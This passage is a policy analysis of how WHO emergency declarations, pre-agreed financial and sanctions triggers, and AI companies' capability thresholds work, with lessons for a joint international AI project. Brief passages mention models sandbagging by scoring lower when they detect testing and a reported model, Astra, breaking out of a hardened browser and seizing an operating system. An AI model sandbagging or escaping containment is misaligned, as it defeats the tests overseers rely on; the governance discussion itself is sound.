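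Governments may also have reasons not to report outbreaks. At the *ESWI pandemic preparedness summit* in 2022, David Heymann of Chatham House said that some countries had not reported infections under the original 1969 regulations, partly to avoid sanctions that would hurt their economies. A government hosting a data centre for a joint AI project might similarly hesitate to report a break-in if the other members could respond by moving the work elsewhere.

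### Emergencies declared since 2009

The table measures time from the first official notice or alert about each event. *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency* (Mullen, Potter and colleagues, 2020) gives several of the dates up to January 2020. Polio and the 2024 mpox emergency have no starting date because the affected countries had long been reporting cases.

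| Emergency | First notice | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days from notice to meeting | Days from meeting to declaration | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza | April 18, 2009 | April 25, 2009 | April 25, 2009 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Polio | – | April 28, 2014 | May 5, 2014 | – | 7 | – |
| Ebola, West Africa | March 23, 2014 | August 6, 2014 | August 8, 2014 | 136 | 2 | 138 |
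| Zika | December 1, 2015 | February 1, 2016 | February 1, 2016 | 62 | 0 | 62 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | August 1, 2018 | October 17, 2018 | July 17, 2019 | 77 | 273 | 350 |
| COVID-19 | December 31, 2019 | January 22, 2020 | January 30, 2020 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| Mpox | May 7, 2022 | June 23, 2022 | July 23, 2022 | 47 | 30 | 77 |
| Mpox | – | August 14, 2024 | August 14, 2024 | – | 0 | – |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), Congo and Uganda | May 5, 2026 | May 19, 2026 | May 17, 2026 | 14 | Declared 2 days earlier | 12 |

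The totals depend heavily on the starting date. For Zika, the table starts with an alert about neurological disorders, because the committee considered those disorders, not Zika itself, to be the emergency. If the count began in May 2015, when Brazil confirmed that the virus was spreading there, the total would be almost nine months. For the 2026 Ebola outbreak, the total is 23 days if counted from the first known patient's symptoms, 12 if counted from the alert to WHO, and two if counted from laboratory confirmation.

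The median delay for the seven emergencies with a starting date is 62 days. In six of the eight cases where the committee met before the declaration, the declaration came within eight days of the first meeting. Most of the delay usually came before that meeting. Across H1N1, West African Ebola, Zika, COVID-19 and the first mpox emergency, 274 of the 314 total days passed before the committee first met.

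The short interval between the first meeting and a declaration may partly reflect when directors-general call that meeting. If they wait until the case for an emergency is strong, the experts have little left to dispute.

The table also leaves out events that never became a PHEIC. The committee on MERS, a respiratory disease caused by another coronavirus, first met about ten months after the first notification in September 2012. It met ten times by September 2015 without recommending a declaration, even though South Korea had 186 confirmed cases that year. Committees also advised against declarations for yellow fever in 2016 and for an earlier Congolese Ebola outbreak in 2018. An average based only on declared emergencies therefore makes the process look faster than it is, as an average for EU laws would if it left out pending proposals.

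### West African Ebola in 2014

WHO published its notification of Ebola in Guinea on March 23, 2014. The emergency committee did not meet until August 6, when Guinea, Liberia, Nigeria and Sierra Leone had all reported cases. The committee took two days to find that the outbreak met all three criteria for an emergency.

*Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, an article about the outbreak in Liberia, argues that the outbreak already qualified as an emergency in March. It attributes WHO's hesitation partly to the organization's gradual shift from active disease control to setting guidelines, which accelerated after critics accused it of overreacting to H1N1. According to *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)*, the 2009 declaration drew complaints that it caused unnecessary fear, and several member states did not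 follow the recommendations. After governments criticize one declaration, an agency's head may wait longer to make another.

Later reviews were harsh, and *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* quotes a finding of "significant and unjustifiable delay" in the declaration. Some reviews concluded that better preparation and a faster, more coordinated response might have prevented most of the roughly 11,000 deaths. That estimate reflects much more than the timing of the declaration, since the affected countries also lacked trained staff, money and the means to detect cases.

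### The refusals before July 2019

In the Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018, the committee met early enough but three times declined to recommend a declaration. At its first two meetings, in October 2018 and April 2019, it saw a high risk of spread within Congo and the region but thought the disease was unlikely to travel beyond the neighbouring countries. Mullen and colleagues point out that the committee did not explain why spread to a neighbouring country would not meet the criterion of international spread.

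By the third meeting, on June 14, patients had carried the disease into Uganda. The committee called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had spread internationally, and urged other countries to provide more money and support. It still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria. It recommended a declaration 33 days later, on July 17, after doctors confirmed a case in Goma, a large city on the border with Rwanda.

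The experts had evidently weighed more than the definition of a PHEIC, since they discussed how a declaration would affect the response and what unintended consequences it could have. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has also worried that declarations lead countries to restrict travel and trade. That concern was reasonable, because such restrictions can make an outbreak worse by pushing travellers toward unmonitored border crossings. But outsiders could no longer tell whether the committee thought the outbreak was less dangerous or thought a declaration would do harm.

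Experts in a joint AI project might likewise avoid declaring a serious incident if the declaration automatically cut off a member or closed a data centre. The members could instead ask the experts only whether an incident met the criteria, and let the executive choose the response.

### COVID-19 in January 2020

WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, on December 31, 2019. It convened its Emergency Committee on January 22, 2020, and the members asked for more information from China. The next day they were almost equally divided, and the committee advised that it was too early to declare an emergency. It met again on January 30, and Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared a public health emergency of international concern that day.

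The committee changed its advice in only seven days, but in that time confirmed cases worldwide rose from 581 on January 23 to 7,818 on January 30, according to WHO's daily reports. Better testing probably accounts for part of the increase. Even so, a committee that waits for certainty about something growing this fast may face a very different situation at its next meeting.

Tedros also complained that he could declare only a full emergency or none, and asked for intermediate levels. The existing rules gave a divided committee no lower level of alert to recommend.

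### Mpox in 2022

The United Kingdom notified WHO of a case of mpox, a viral disease that causes a painful rash, on May 7, 2022. On June 23 the committee advised against declaring an emergency, though some members disagreed. By then 47 countries had reported about 3,000 cases since early May. When the committee met again on July 21, there were more than 16,000 cases in 75 countries, but nine members opposed a declaration and six supported one. Tedros declared an emergency on July 23, the first time a Director-General had done so without the committee's support.

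The committee's experts were almost evenly split, but their role was only advisory, so the Director-General could resolve the matter in two days. If the Regulations had required a majority of the committee, WHO would not have declared an emergency that July.

This independence has drawn criticism. Pielke's *WHO Declarations of Public Health Emergencies Need to Better Use Expert Advice* quotes the legal scholar David Fidler, who calls the power to declare a PHEIC radical. If a Director-General often overruled the experts, their advice would be a weaker check on that power. In 2022, however, the Director-General published the reasons for his decision, so governments and outside experts could judge it. The head of a joint AI project who acted on divided advice could also be required to publish reasons.

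### Studies of consistency and delay

Mullen and colleagues examined 66 committee statements on nine events, from H1N1 to COVID-19. For each, they recorded which of the three criteria the committee gave as a reason for its advice and how it explained them. They found that committees often interpreted the criteria vaguely and applied them inconsistently:

- **Zika:** The committee recommended a declaration without mentioning a risk of international spread or the need for a coordinated response.
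- **Yellow fever:** The committee described a risk of international spread and a need for more international support, but advised against a declaration.
- **New viruses:** For H1N1 and Zika, committees treated the lack of knowledge about the virus as a reason to call the event extraordinary. They never did so for MERS or COVID-19, which also involved poorly understood viruses.

The study covers only official statements, not the press conferences where officials sometimes explained more, so some committees may have reasoned more consistently than their statements suggest. Mullen and colleagues recommend that every statement address each criterion separately, with evidence, and that committees include legal experts.

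Declaring a PHEIC has no numerical limits like those for moving the International Space Station, and such limits would be hard to set for new diseases. If an AI project also had to rely on judgment, its members would benefit from a written explanation of each decision that later experts could follow.

*Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (Hoffman and Silverberg, 2018) compares the H1N1, West African Ebola and Zika outbreaks, following each from its source to collective action. It concludes that slow international mobilization caused more delay than poor surveillance. It also considers seven hypotheses about what speeds or slows a response. The cases supported the hypotheses that the world responds sooner when a disease is new, when the outbreak does not coincide with holidays, and when Americans are among the infected. They did not support the expectation that more severe or larger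 threats get a quicker response.

Three outbreaks are too few to settle Hoffman and Silverberg's seven hypotheses, which they offer for further testing. Their main conclusion fits the West African Ebola outbreak, when WHO waited 136 days to convene the committee. It fits less well in 2026, when doctors and laboratories took longer to identify the disease than WHO took to declare an emergency.

WHO cannot remove all of the earlier delay itself. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* explains that WHO generally needs laboratory confirmation and the consent of national authorities before it verifies an outbreak. A joint AI project could avoid part of this problem by giving its central staff direct access to security logs and test results, so they would not depend on a member government for the first warning.

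### The amended Regulations and the 2026 Ebola emergency

WHO's members adopted amendments to the Regulations on June 1, 2024, and these took effect on September 19, 2025. The United States rejected them. The amendments add a level above the ordinary PHEIC, called a pandemic emergency. It applies to a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
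- It has exceeded the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It has caused substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and enhanced international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria, the Director-General does not have to wait until hospitals are full. He still makes the decision, with advice from the same kind of committee, and the temporary recommendations remain non-binding. The new level does not solve the problem Tedros described in 2020, because it adds an alert level above the existing emergency but none below it.

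WHO first applied the amended procedure to a new emergency in May 2026, when Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola disease, was spreading in Congo and Uganda. WHO (2026) describes how Congolese officials identified it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 24 | The first known patient, a health worker, develops symptoms |
| May 5 | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness that killed four health workers in four days |
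| May 13 | A rapid response team investigates |
| May 15 | A laboratory in Kinshasa confirms the virus, and Congo declares an outbreak |
| May 17 | WHO publishes the declaration of a PHEIC |
| May 19 | The emergency committee meets |
| May 22 | WHO issues temporary recommendations |

WHO's outbreak report dates the Director-General's decision to May 16, the day before the formal statement. It also refers to a "four-week detection gap" between the first symptoms and confirmation, although the dates it gives are about three weeks apart.

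Part of that gap was technical. A provincial laboratory tested 20 samples for Ebola and found nothing, because its equipment could not detect this species of the virus. The samples then had to go to Kinshasa. An AI project could lose time similarly if its safety tests covered only known kinds of dangerous behaviour and staff were reassured by a negative result.

Tedros declared a PHEIC at most two days after the laboratory identified the virus. He consulted Congo and Uganda first, but made the declaration before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done in the eight earlier cases. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus in the Democratic Republic* (2026) explains the decision criterion by criterion, much as Mullen and colleagues had recommended, and concludes that the outbreak was not a pandemic emergency. The committee agreed that the outbreak was a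 PHEIC but not a pandemic emergency, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026).

Acting before the committee met saved only two days. The two governments' cooperation may have saved more time, because WHO did not have to dispute the facts with either. The Director-General publicly thanked both for being frank about the risk.

### From declaration to action

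A declaration is meant partly to warn countries, and does not oblige them to close a border, treat a patient or spend money. Jee (2020), who served on the COVID-19 committee, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one aim of the declaration was to get countries with weak health systems to prepare promptly. WHO published a response plan on February 3, 2020, four days after the declaration.

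Most governments acted more slowly than WHO. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the global response to COVID-19 at the request of WHO's members, concluded in 2021 that February 2020 was a lost month. Many countries waited to see how the disease developed and took strong measures only in March, after it had begun to spread widely. WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic on March 11, 41 days after declaring the emergency. The term "pandemic" had no legal effect under the International Health Regulations at the time, but it seems to have prompted more government action than the emergency declaration did.

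In *Coronavirus*, Clift (2020) asks whether earlier WHO announcements could have changed the course of events. The Panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the committee's first meeting, about a week sooner. But if most governments had responded during that extra week as they did in February, declaring earlier would have made little difference. It would have helped mainly the minority of countries that acted on the declaration at once.

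The 2026 Ebola outbreak is a clearer example, because WHO declared an emergency so quickly, when Congo had eight laboratory-confirmed cases. By November 17 Congo had 11,613, with 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) records that by the time of that meeting, in August, Uganda, which was under the same declaration, had reported no new cases since July 16.

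The two countries faced different tasks. Uganda's first cases were travellers from Congo, while in Congo the virus had been spreading undetected in an area with armed conflict and a highly mobile population. No approved vaccine or treatment existed. The comparison therefore cannot show how much better Uganda's response was, but it does show that the date of a declaration alone determines little about the course of an outbreak.

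Governments and aid organizations expanded the response. A joint statement by United Nations agencies and their partners, published in allAfrica's *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (2026), reports that the number of laboratories in Congo able to diagnose Ebola grew from two to more than two dozen in six months, and almost 2,000 treatment beds were available. But two thirds of confirmed deaths occurred outside treatment centres, a sign that responders were finding infections too late. Late pay for health workers also slowed the response.

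Ordinary outbreaks show a similar pattern. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* examined outbreaks in WHO's African Region in 2024 and found significant delays, especially between detecting an outbreak and starting the response. Countries notified most outbreaks within the recommended time. The study did not include every outbreak, and it used national notification dates because district dates were unavailable.

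The head of a joint AI project could likewise declare a security emergency within an hour, then wait weeks for members to send engineers or pay for replacement equipment. The wait would be shorter only if members had already decided which staff and money a declaration would make available.

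## Triggers and authorizations agreed in advance

Governments can avoid much of the delay after an alarm by agreeing on their response beforehand. A pre-agreed trigger is a measurable condition that starts the response without another meeting. The speed of these responses has varied widely. In 2025 a Caribbean insurer made its first payment to Jamaica six days after a hurricane, while in 2020 the World Bank's pandemic bonds took four and a half months to pay out for COVID-19.

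### What the members have to settle

To replace a meeting with a trigger, members have to agree on five things:

- **Indicator:** what they will measure, such as wind speed, confirmed infections or an AI model's score on a hacking test.
- **Threshold:** the value that sets off the response.
- **Verifier:** who takes the measurement and certifies the result.
- **Response:** what happens next, and who carries it out.
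- **Funding:** the money, staff and legal powers for the response, which members set aside beforehand.

If they leave one of these open, they will have to settle it during the emergency.

Members can also choose how binding the arrangement is. With an automatic trigger, the response follows once the verifier certifies the result. Members can instead let the response go ahead unless they agree to stop it. An advance authorization is looser than either, because it permits but does not require an executive to spend or act up to a limit.

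### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the West African Ebola epidemic to get money quickly to the poorest countries. According to Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, the facility's insurance consisted of $320 million in bonds and $105 million in swaps, which are contracts with similar terms. If an outbreak met the conditions in these contracts, investors would lose part of their money and the facility would give it to the affected countries.

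Artemis reported that the COVID-19 outbreak passed the limits for cases and deaths early and by a wide margin. But the terms also required 12 weeks to pass and cases in poor countries to grow exponentially, and the growth condition was the last to be met, according to Euromoney's *Poorest countries finally set to get World Bank pandemic bond funds*. The dates in the table come from Artemis, Central Banking's *World Bank pays out after triggering pandemic bonds*, the World Bank (2020) and ProgramBusiness' *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020).

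| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since December 31, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| March 23 | The outbreak reaches the required 12 weeks | 83 |
| March 31 | The outbreak meets the last condition | 91 |
| April 17 | AIR Worldwide, the independent verifier, reports that the outbreak has met all conditions | 108 |
| April 27 | The facility's steering body divides $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| May 15 | Scheduled payment | 136 |

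The outbreak met the last condition for a PEF payout two months after WHO declared an emergency. The poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases at that point and 35,195 by April 24, according to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020).

The waiting period and the growth test probably protected investors from paying for outbreaks that soon died out. Without them, investors would presumably have demanded more interest. The other 45 days are harder to justify. AIR Worldwide took 17 of them to certify figures that already existed, and the steering body then had to divide the money, although the Bank could have written a formula for that in 2017. The bonds had also paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic in eastern Congo, which killed more than 2,000 people. The World Bank closed the facility in April 2021.

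### Hurricane insurance in the Caribbean

The Caribbean Catastrophe Risk Insurance Facility (CCRIF) insures governments against storms, earthquakes and heavy rain. It pays according to an event's intensity and a computer model's estimate of the losses, so nobody has to inspect the damage first (Bolivar, 2025, *CCRIF SPC to disburse US$70.8 million to Jamaica following Hurricane Melissa*).

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025. Three days later, CCRIF (2025) announced a payout of $70.8 million, its largest ever, subject to a final check of the model. It paid $8 million on November 3 and promised the remaining $62.8 million by November 13, according to Insurance Journal (2025). CCRIF aims to pay within 14 days of an event. The November 13 date meets that target or, counting from landfall, misses it by about two days.

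Insurance that pays on a trigger agreed in advance is easier to arrange for a storm than for a pandemic, because a storm's path and wind speed are known within hours. CCRIF also had only one government to pay, and it sent part of the money before it had finished checking. After a security breach, a joint AI project could likewise release a small sum on the first credible alarm and the rest after verification.

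Jamaica's prime minister said the country could draw on up to $1.5 billion in savings, credit lines and insurance, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). CCRIF's insurance payments made up about 6% of that. The credit lines are a form of advance authorization, since the government could borrow when it chose without negotiating a new loan.

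### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council endorsed a nuclear agreement with Iran in Resolution 2231 of July 2015 and lifted its earlier sanctions. To reimpose sanctions, the Council would normally need a new resolution, which any of its five permanent members could veto. Under a mechanism known as snapback, any party to the agreement could instead notify the Council of a serious violation, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* notes that the mechanism was designed to prevent a veto. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could veto any resolution to keep the sanctions lifted.

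France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their notification on August 28, 2025. Russia and China had proposed extending the agreement and the resolution by six months (Security Council Report, *Iran*, 2025). The Council did not adopt an extension, and the sanctions returned on September 27, 30 days after the notification. The resolution was due to expire on October 18, so a notification sent after September 18 would have been too late for the 30-day period to finish.

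The mechanism ran on schedule, but several governments rejected the result. The Russian Mission to the UN said the notification had "no legal or procedural force" and that Russia would not recognize any step that followed. Russia argued that the Europeans could not use the mechanism because they had broken their obligations under the agreement. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) said the Europeans had bypassed the agreement's dispute settlement procedure. Britain's ambassador called the notification "entirely legal", according to UN News (2025). In December, Russia and China still denied that the sanctions had returned, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown* (2025).

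### Basis risk and the choice of threshold

Basis risk is insurers' term for the gap between an indicator and the actual harm. The indicator can be high when there is little harm, or low when the harm is great. CCRIF's cyclone policy, for example, covers modelled losses from wind and storm surge, but not rain. Jamaica received another $21.1 million for Melissa's rain only because it had bought a separate rainfall policy, and rainfall takes a few days longer to assess, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2025).

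Basis risk is likely to be greater for AI, because researchers understand the link between a test score and real damage much less well than the link between wind and damaged roofs. A model can do well on a hacking test and still fail against a well-defended network. It can also score below its actual ability if it detects that it is being tested.

Members can lower the threshold to miss fewer dangerous models, but they will then get more false alarms. If d is the chance that a model is dangerous, m the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and f the share of safe models that set off the alarm, the expected cost per model is

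d × m × (cost of a miss) + (1 − d) × f × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a project's models are dangerous, missing one costs $2 billion, and a false alarm costs $50 million in lost computing time.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models missed | 40% | 10% |
| Safe models that set off the alarm | 5% | 25% |
| Expected cost of misses | $80 million | $20 million |
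| Expected cost of false alarms | $2.25 million | $11.25 million |
| Total per model | $82.25 million | $31.25 million |

For every 100 models, the lower threshold prevents three misses and adds 18 false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm. Here a miss is 40 times as bad. But if only 1% of models were dangerous, a miss would have to be 66 times as bad to justify the lower threshold, so the members should keep the high one.

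More than two thirds of the alarms at the lower threshold would be false, even if 10% of models were dangerous. Staff might start to ignore them, and governments might lose patience with repeated pauses. Members could reduce both problems by setting two thresholds. At the lower one, staff would restrict access and run more tests, which costs little and is easy to reverse. They would stop training only at the higher one.

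### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies have adopted triggers based on what their models can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends the safeguards.

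The first version of OpenAI's framework had four levels. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, regrets the loss of "Low" and "Medium" because they helped readers judge how close a model was to the dangerous levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability must be measurable, among other criteria, for OpenAI to track it this way. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, is in a separate research category, so triggers are weakest against a behaviour that could defeat them.

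Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. The definition sets no minimum number for "many", so OpenAI has to use judgment.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system, OpenAI decided on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical threshold. A trigger that required proof would have left the work unrestricted for those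 25 days.

OpenAI also judged on September 1 that its safeguards were good enough for release, having chosen the indicator, run most of the tests and designed the response itself. It was rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. A revision made sense because much of the document dated from 2023, when such models were hypothetical. But a company that can revise a threshold as its model reaches it can also weaken that threshold. Since 2025, the framework has allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

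Anthropic weakened a trigger before any model had set it off. In February 2026, the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

In November Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, so that it could improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had chosen to do this without any safety incident, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check when training begins. Members of a joint project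 could answer that objection by giving an outside verifier the schedule and access to the computing logs.

Amodei now wants the law to set such limits. He proposes letting authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model that reaches a capability level without the safeguards required for that level. He also wants companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The agency in charge could extend the wait. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version that starts when a model finishes training. An outside verifier could confirm that date far more easily than a level of hacking ability. Some members of Congress think this is too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic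 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Indicators that stop working

An indicator can also stop being useful when models improve so much that the test no longer separates them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

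METR's time horizon shows how quickly this can happen. It measures the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's January 2026 estimate for GPT-5, released in August 2025, was about three and a half hours. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

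Suppose that governments had agreed in August 2025 to pause training once a model's horizon reached 24 hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, a model would have reached 24 hours around July 2026. It would have passed 16 hours, the longest horizon the verifier could measure, in late April, more than two months before the trigger was due.

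In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as an indicator that should last longer. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower values are better. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics below 0.8. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit they will not pass until they can monitor their models better.

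Perplexity does not top out at 100% like a test score, but its basis risk is large. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports Pachocki's own caveats that it does not correspond directly to any task people care about and that companies measure it on different data. It also misses improvements from later stages of development, such as step-by-step reasoning before answering, which makes a model much more capable without changing its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

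Members of a joint AI project could write an expiry rule into each trigger. If the verifier could no longer measure the indicator reliably, the project would treat the threshold as reached until the members approved a new test. Staff would have a reason to replace a test before it expired, since the project would otherwise have to pause. OpenAI did something similar when it restricted Astra because it could not rule out the danger.

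### A pre-approved ceiling for chips

Advance authorization suits the purchase of chips, because members can predict that the project will need more but cannot predict when a manufacturer will make a good offer. They could approve a total for several years and divide it into tranches, which the executive director could spend once the project met certain conditions. In this invented example, the members approve $7 billion over three years:

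| Tranche | Ceiling | Conditions | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $1 billion | The site has a power contract, and the price is at most 10% above the market rate | Outside procurement auditor |
| Second year | $2 billion | The same, and the project has used at least 80% of its existing computing capacity for three months | Outside procurement auditor |
| Third year | $4 billion | The same, and the project has passed a security inspection in the past six months | Outside security inspectors |

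The ceiling doubles each year to keep up with the rising cost of a leading chip cluster.

In the earlier example of a chip offer that lapses after 45 days, the project needed 32 days even with the money authorized in advance, because members still voted by correspondence. With a tranche, members would not vote. Notice would take 3 days, preparation 14, a check of the conditions 4 and the release of funds 5, for a total of 26 days. If the verifiers certified the conditions every quarter, the project could save the 4 days spent checking them.

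OpenAI used a similar condition in August, when it restarted its largest training run only after new safety and security requirements were in place. A joint project's conditions should be facts that an auditor can confirm. If a tranche depended on "satisfactory progress", for example, members would have to meet to decide what that meant.

An authorization is useful only if the money exists, so Congress and the EU would have to set their shares aside beforehand. Members may also hesitate to approve $4 billion for a year they know little about. They could keep the right to freeze a later tranche by a two-thirds vote, and without that vote the purchase would go ahead. If a single member could freeze it, the authorization would be little better than a silence procedure.

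### When a member disowns a trigger

Governments may accept a trigger while it seems remote and reject it once its conditions are met. The dispute over Iran supports this objection, and so does Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge when competition made pausing a greater disadvantage. A government that believed a pause would hand the lead to a rival would have a strong reason to claim the test was faulty.

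How much harm this does depends on who has to carry out the response. UN sanctions work only if each country enforces them at its own ports and banks, so Russia and China could refuse to take part. The investors in the pandemic bonds could not refuse because they had already paid in 2017, and they lost $132.5 million when the outbreak met the conditions. A joint AI project could therefore hold its emergency money in its own account and have its own staff carry out a pause, which would leave it less exposed than relying on members to send money or engineers after an alarm. A government that hosted a data centre could still take control of the site.

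Founders can also remove some grounds for dispute. The treaty could specify whether a member that has broken its own obligations may still use a trigger, and name a panel to rule on such cases before the deadline. It could also delay any loosening of a threshold by six months, so that members could not loosen one just as a model approached it.

Members will sometimes have good reason to reject a trigger, since some alarms will be false. They could keep the power to cancel a pause by a two-thirds vote with published reasons, but the pause would stay in force until they did. Governments that expected to be in the minority would find this hardest to accept. They might insist on higher trigger thresholds before they signed, and the project would then miss a larger number of dangerous models.

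## How the ITU, ICAO and the Basel Committee update technical rules

A joint AI project would have to revise its technical limits often, because tests of AI models can become useless within months. Governments already jointly maintain technical rules in other fields, at very different speeds. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) can approve a technical standard ten weeks after its experts agree that the draft is ready. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) usually takes about two years to adopt a standard, which applies about eight months later. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, published a standard on banks' cryptoassets in December 2022. Almost four years later, it was still reviewing parts of the standard, and the United States and the United Kingdom had refused to apply it as written.

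### Telecommunication standards at the ITU

ITU, a United Nations agency, publishes technical standards called recommendations so that networks and equipment from different companies work together. They are voluntary unless a national law makes them compulsory. Until 1988 ITU approved them only at the end of each four-year study period, so a draft that was ready at a random time waited two years on average. Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* shows how much faster approval became:

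| Period | Typical time for approval |
|---|---|
| Until 1988 | At the end of a four-year period |
| 1989–1993 | Two years |
| 1993–1996 | 18 months |
| 1996–2000 | Nine months |
| Fast procedure adopted in October 2000 | As little as 10 weeks |

ITU calls the fast procedure the alternative approval process. ITU's *About AAP* describes its stages:

1. **Consent:** A study group of experts from governments and companies agrees at a meeting that a draft is mature enough for approval.
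2. **Last call:** Member states and member companies have four weeks to comment. If nobody raises a point of substance, the draft becomes a recommendation.
3. **Judgment:** If there are comments, the experts try to resolve them, and the group's chair and ITU's staff decide on the next step.
4. **Additional review:** Members usually have three more weeks to comment on the revised text. If they still disagree, the draft goes to a meeting of the study group.

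G.964, which covers the connection between a local telephone exchange and the network that reaches its subscribers, was one of the first two standards to pass this way. ITU approved it in March 2001, five months after creating the procedure, according to Light Reading's *ITU Speeds Standards Process*. Light Reading reports that approval takes at least four weeks from the notice of the last call. The remaining six of the ten weeks presumably go to editing the draft and announcing it.

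ITU counts members who do not reply to a last call as consenting, as some councils do under their silence procedures. A single objection at ITU leads to a revision and a short second review, whereas in the Council of the European Union it stops the text. An ITU member can therefore delay a standard by objecting but cannot easily block it.

ITU keeps a traditional approval process for drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbers and international charges. Its staff first consult the member states. The study group can then approve the draft at a meeting if at least 70% of the states that replied agree to let it decide and no state at the meeting objects. Approval typically took nine months in the late 1990s, which is a rough guide to how long this process takes. ITU used the traditional process to revise the rules of its fast process, so that governments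 could point out when late changes to a technical draft had given it policy implications (ITU, 2006).

Governments have to decide early which process to use. A study group cannot reconsider its choice once the last call has begun, according to the rules as set out in a proposed revision by the Asia-Pacific regional telecommunications body (APT, 2020). This prevents a government that dislikes a draft from sending it back to the slower process at the last moment.

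ITU guidelines also advise study groups to wait at least two years in most cases before changing the same text again, unless an amendment only adds to what members agreed or the group finds a significant error or omission (ITU, 2023). This stability helps manufacturers, who design equipment around the standards. A joint AI project that copied the guideline could be stuck with an outdated safety test, though it could perhaps count a test that no longer distinguishes between models as a significant error.

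### World Radiocommunication Conferences

ITU is much slower where its rules are binding. The Radio Regulations are a treaty that assigns radio frequencies to uses such as mobile phones, aviation and satellites. Governments revise the treaty at World Radiocommunication Conferences, which ITU holds every three to four years. Most changes from the conference that ended in December 2023 took effect on January 1, 2025, and the next conference is due in 2027.

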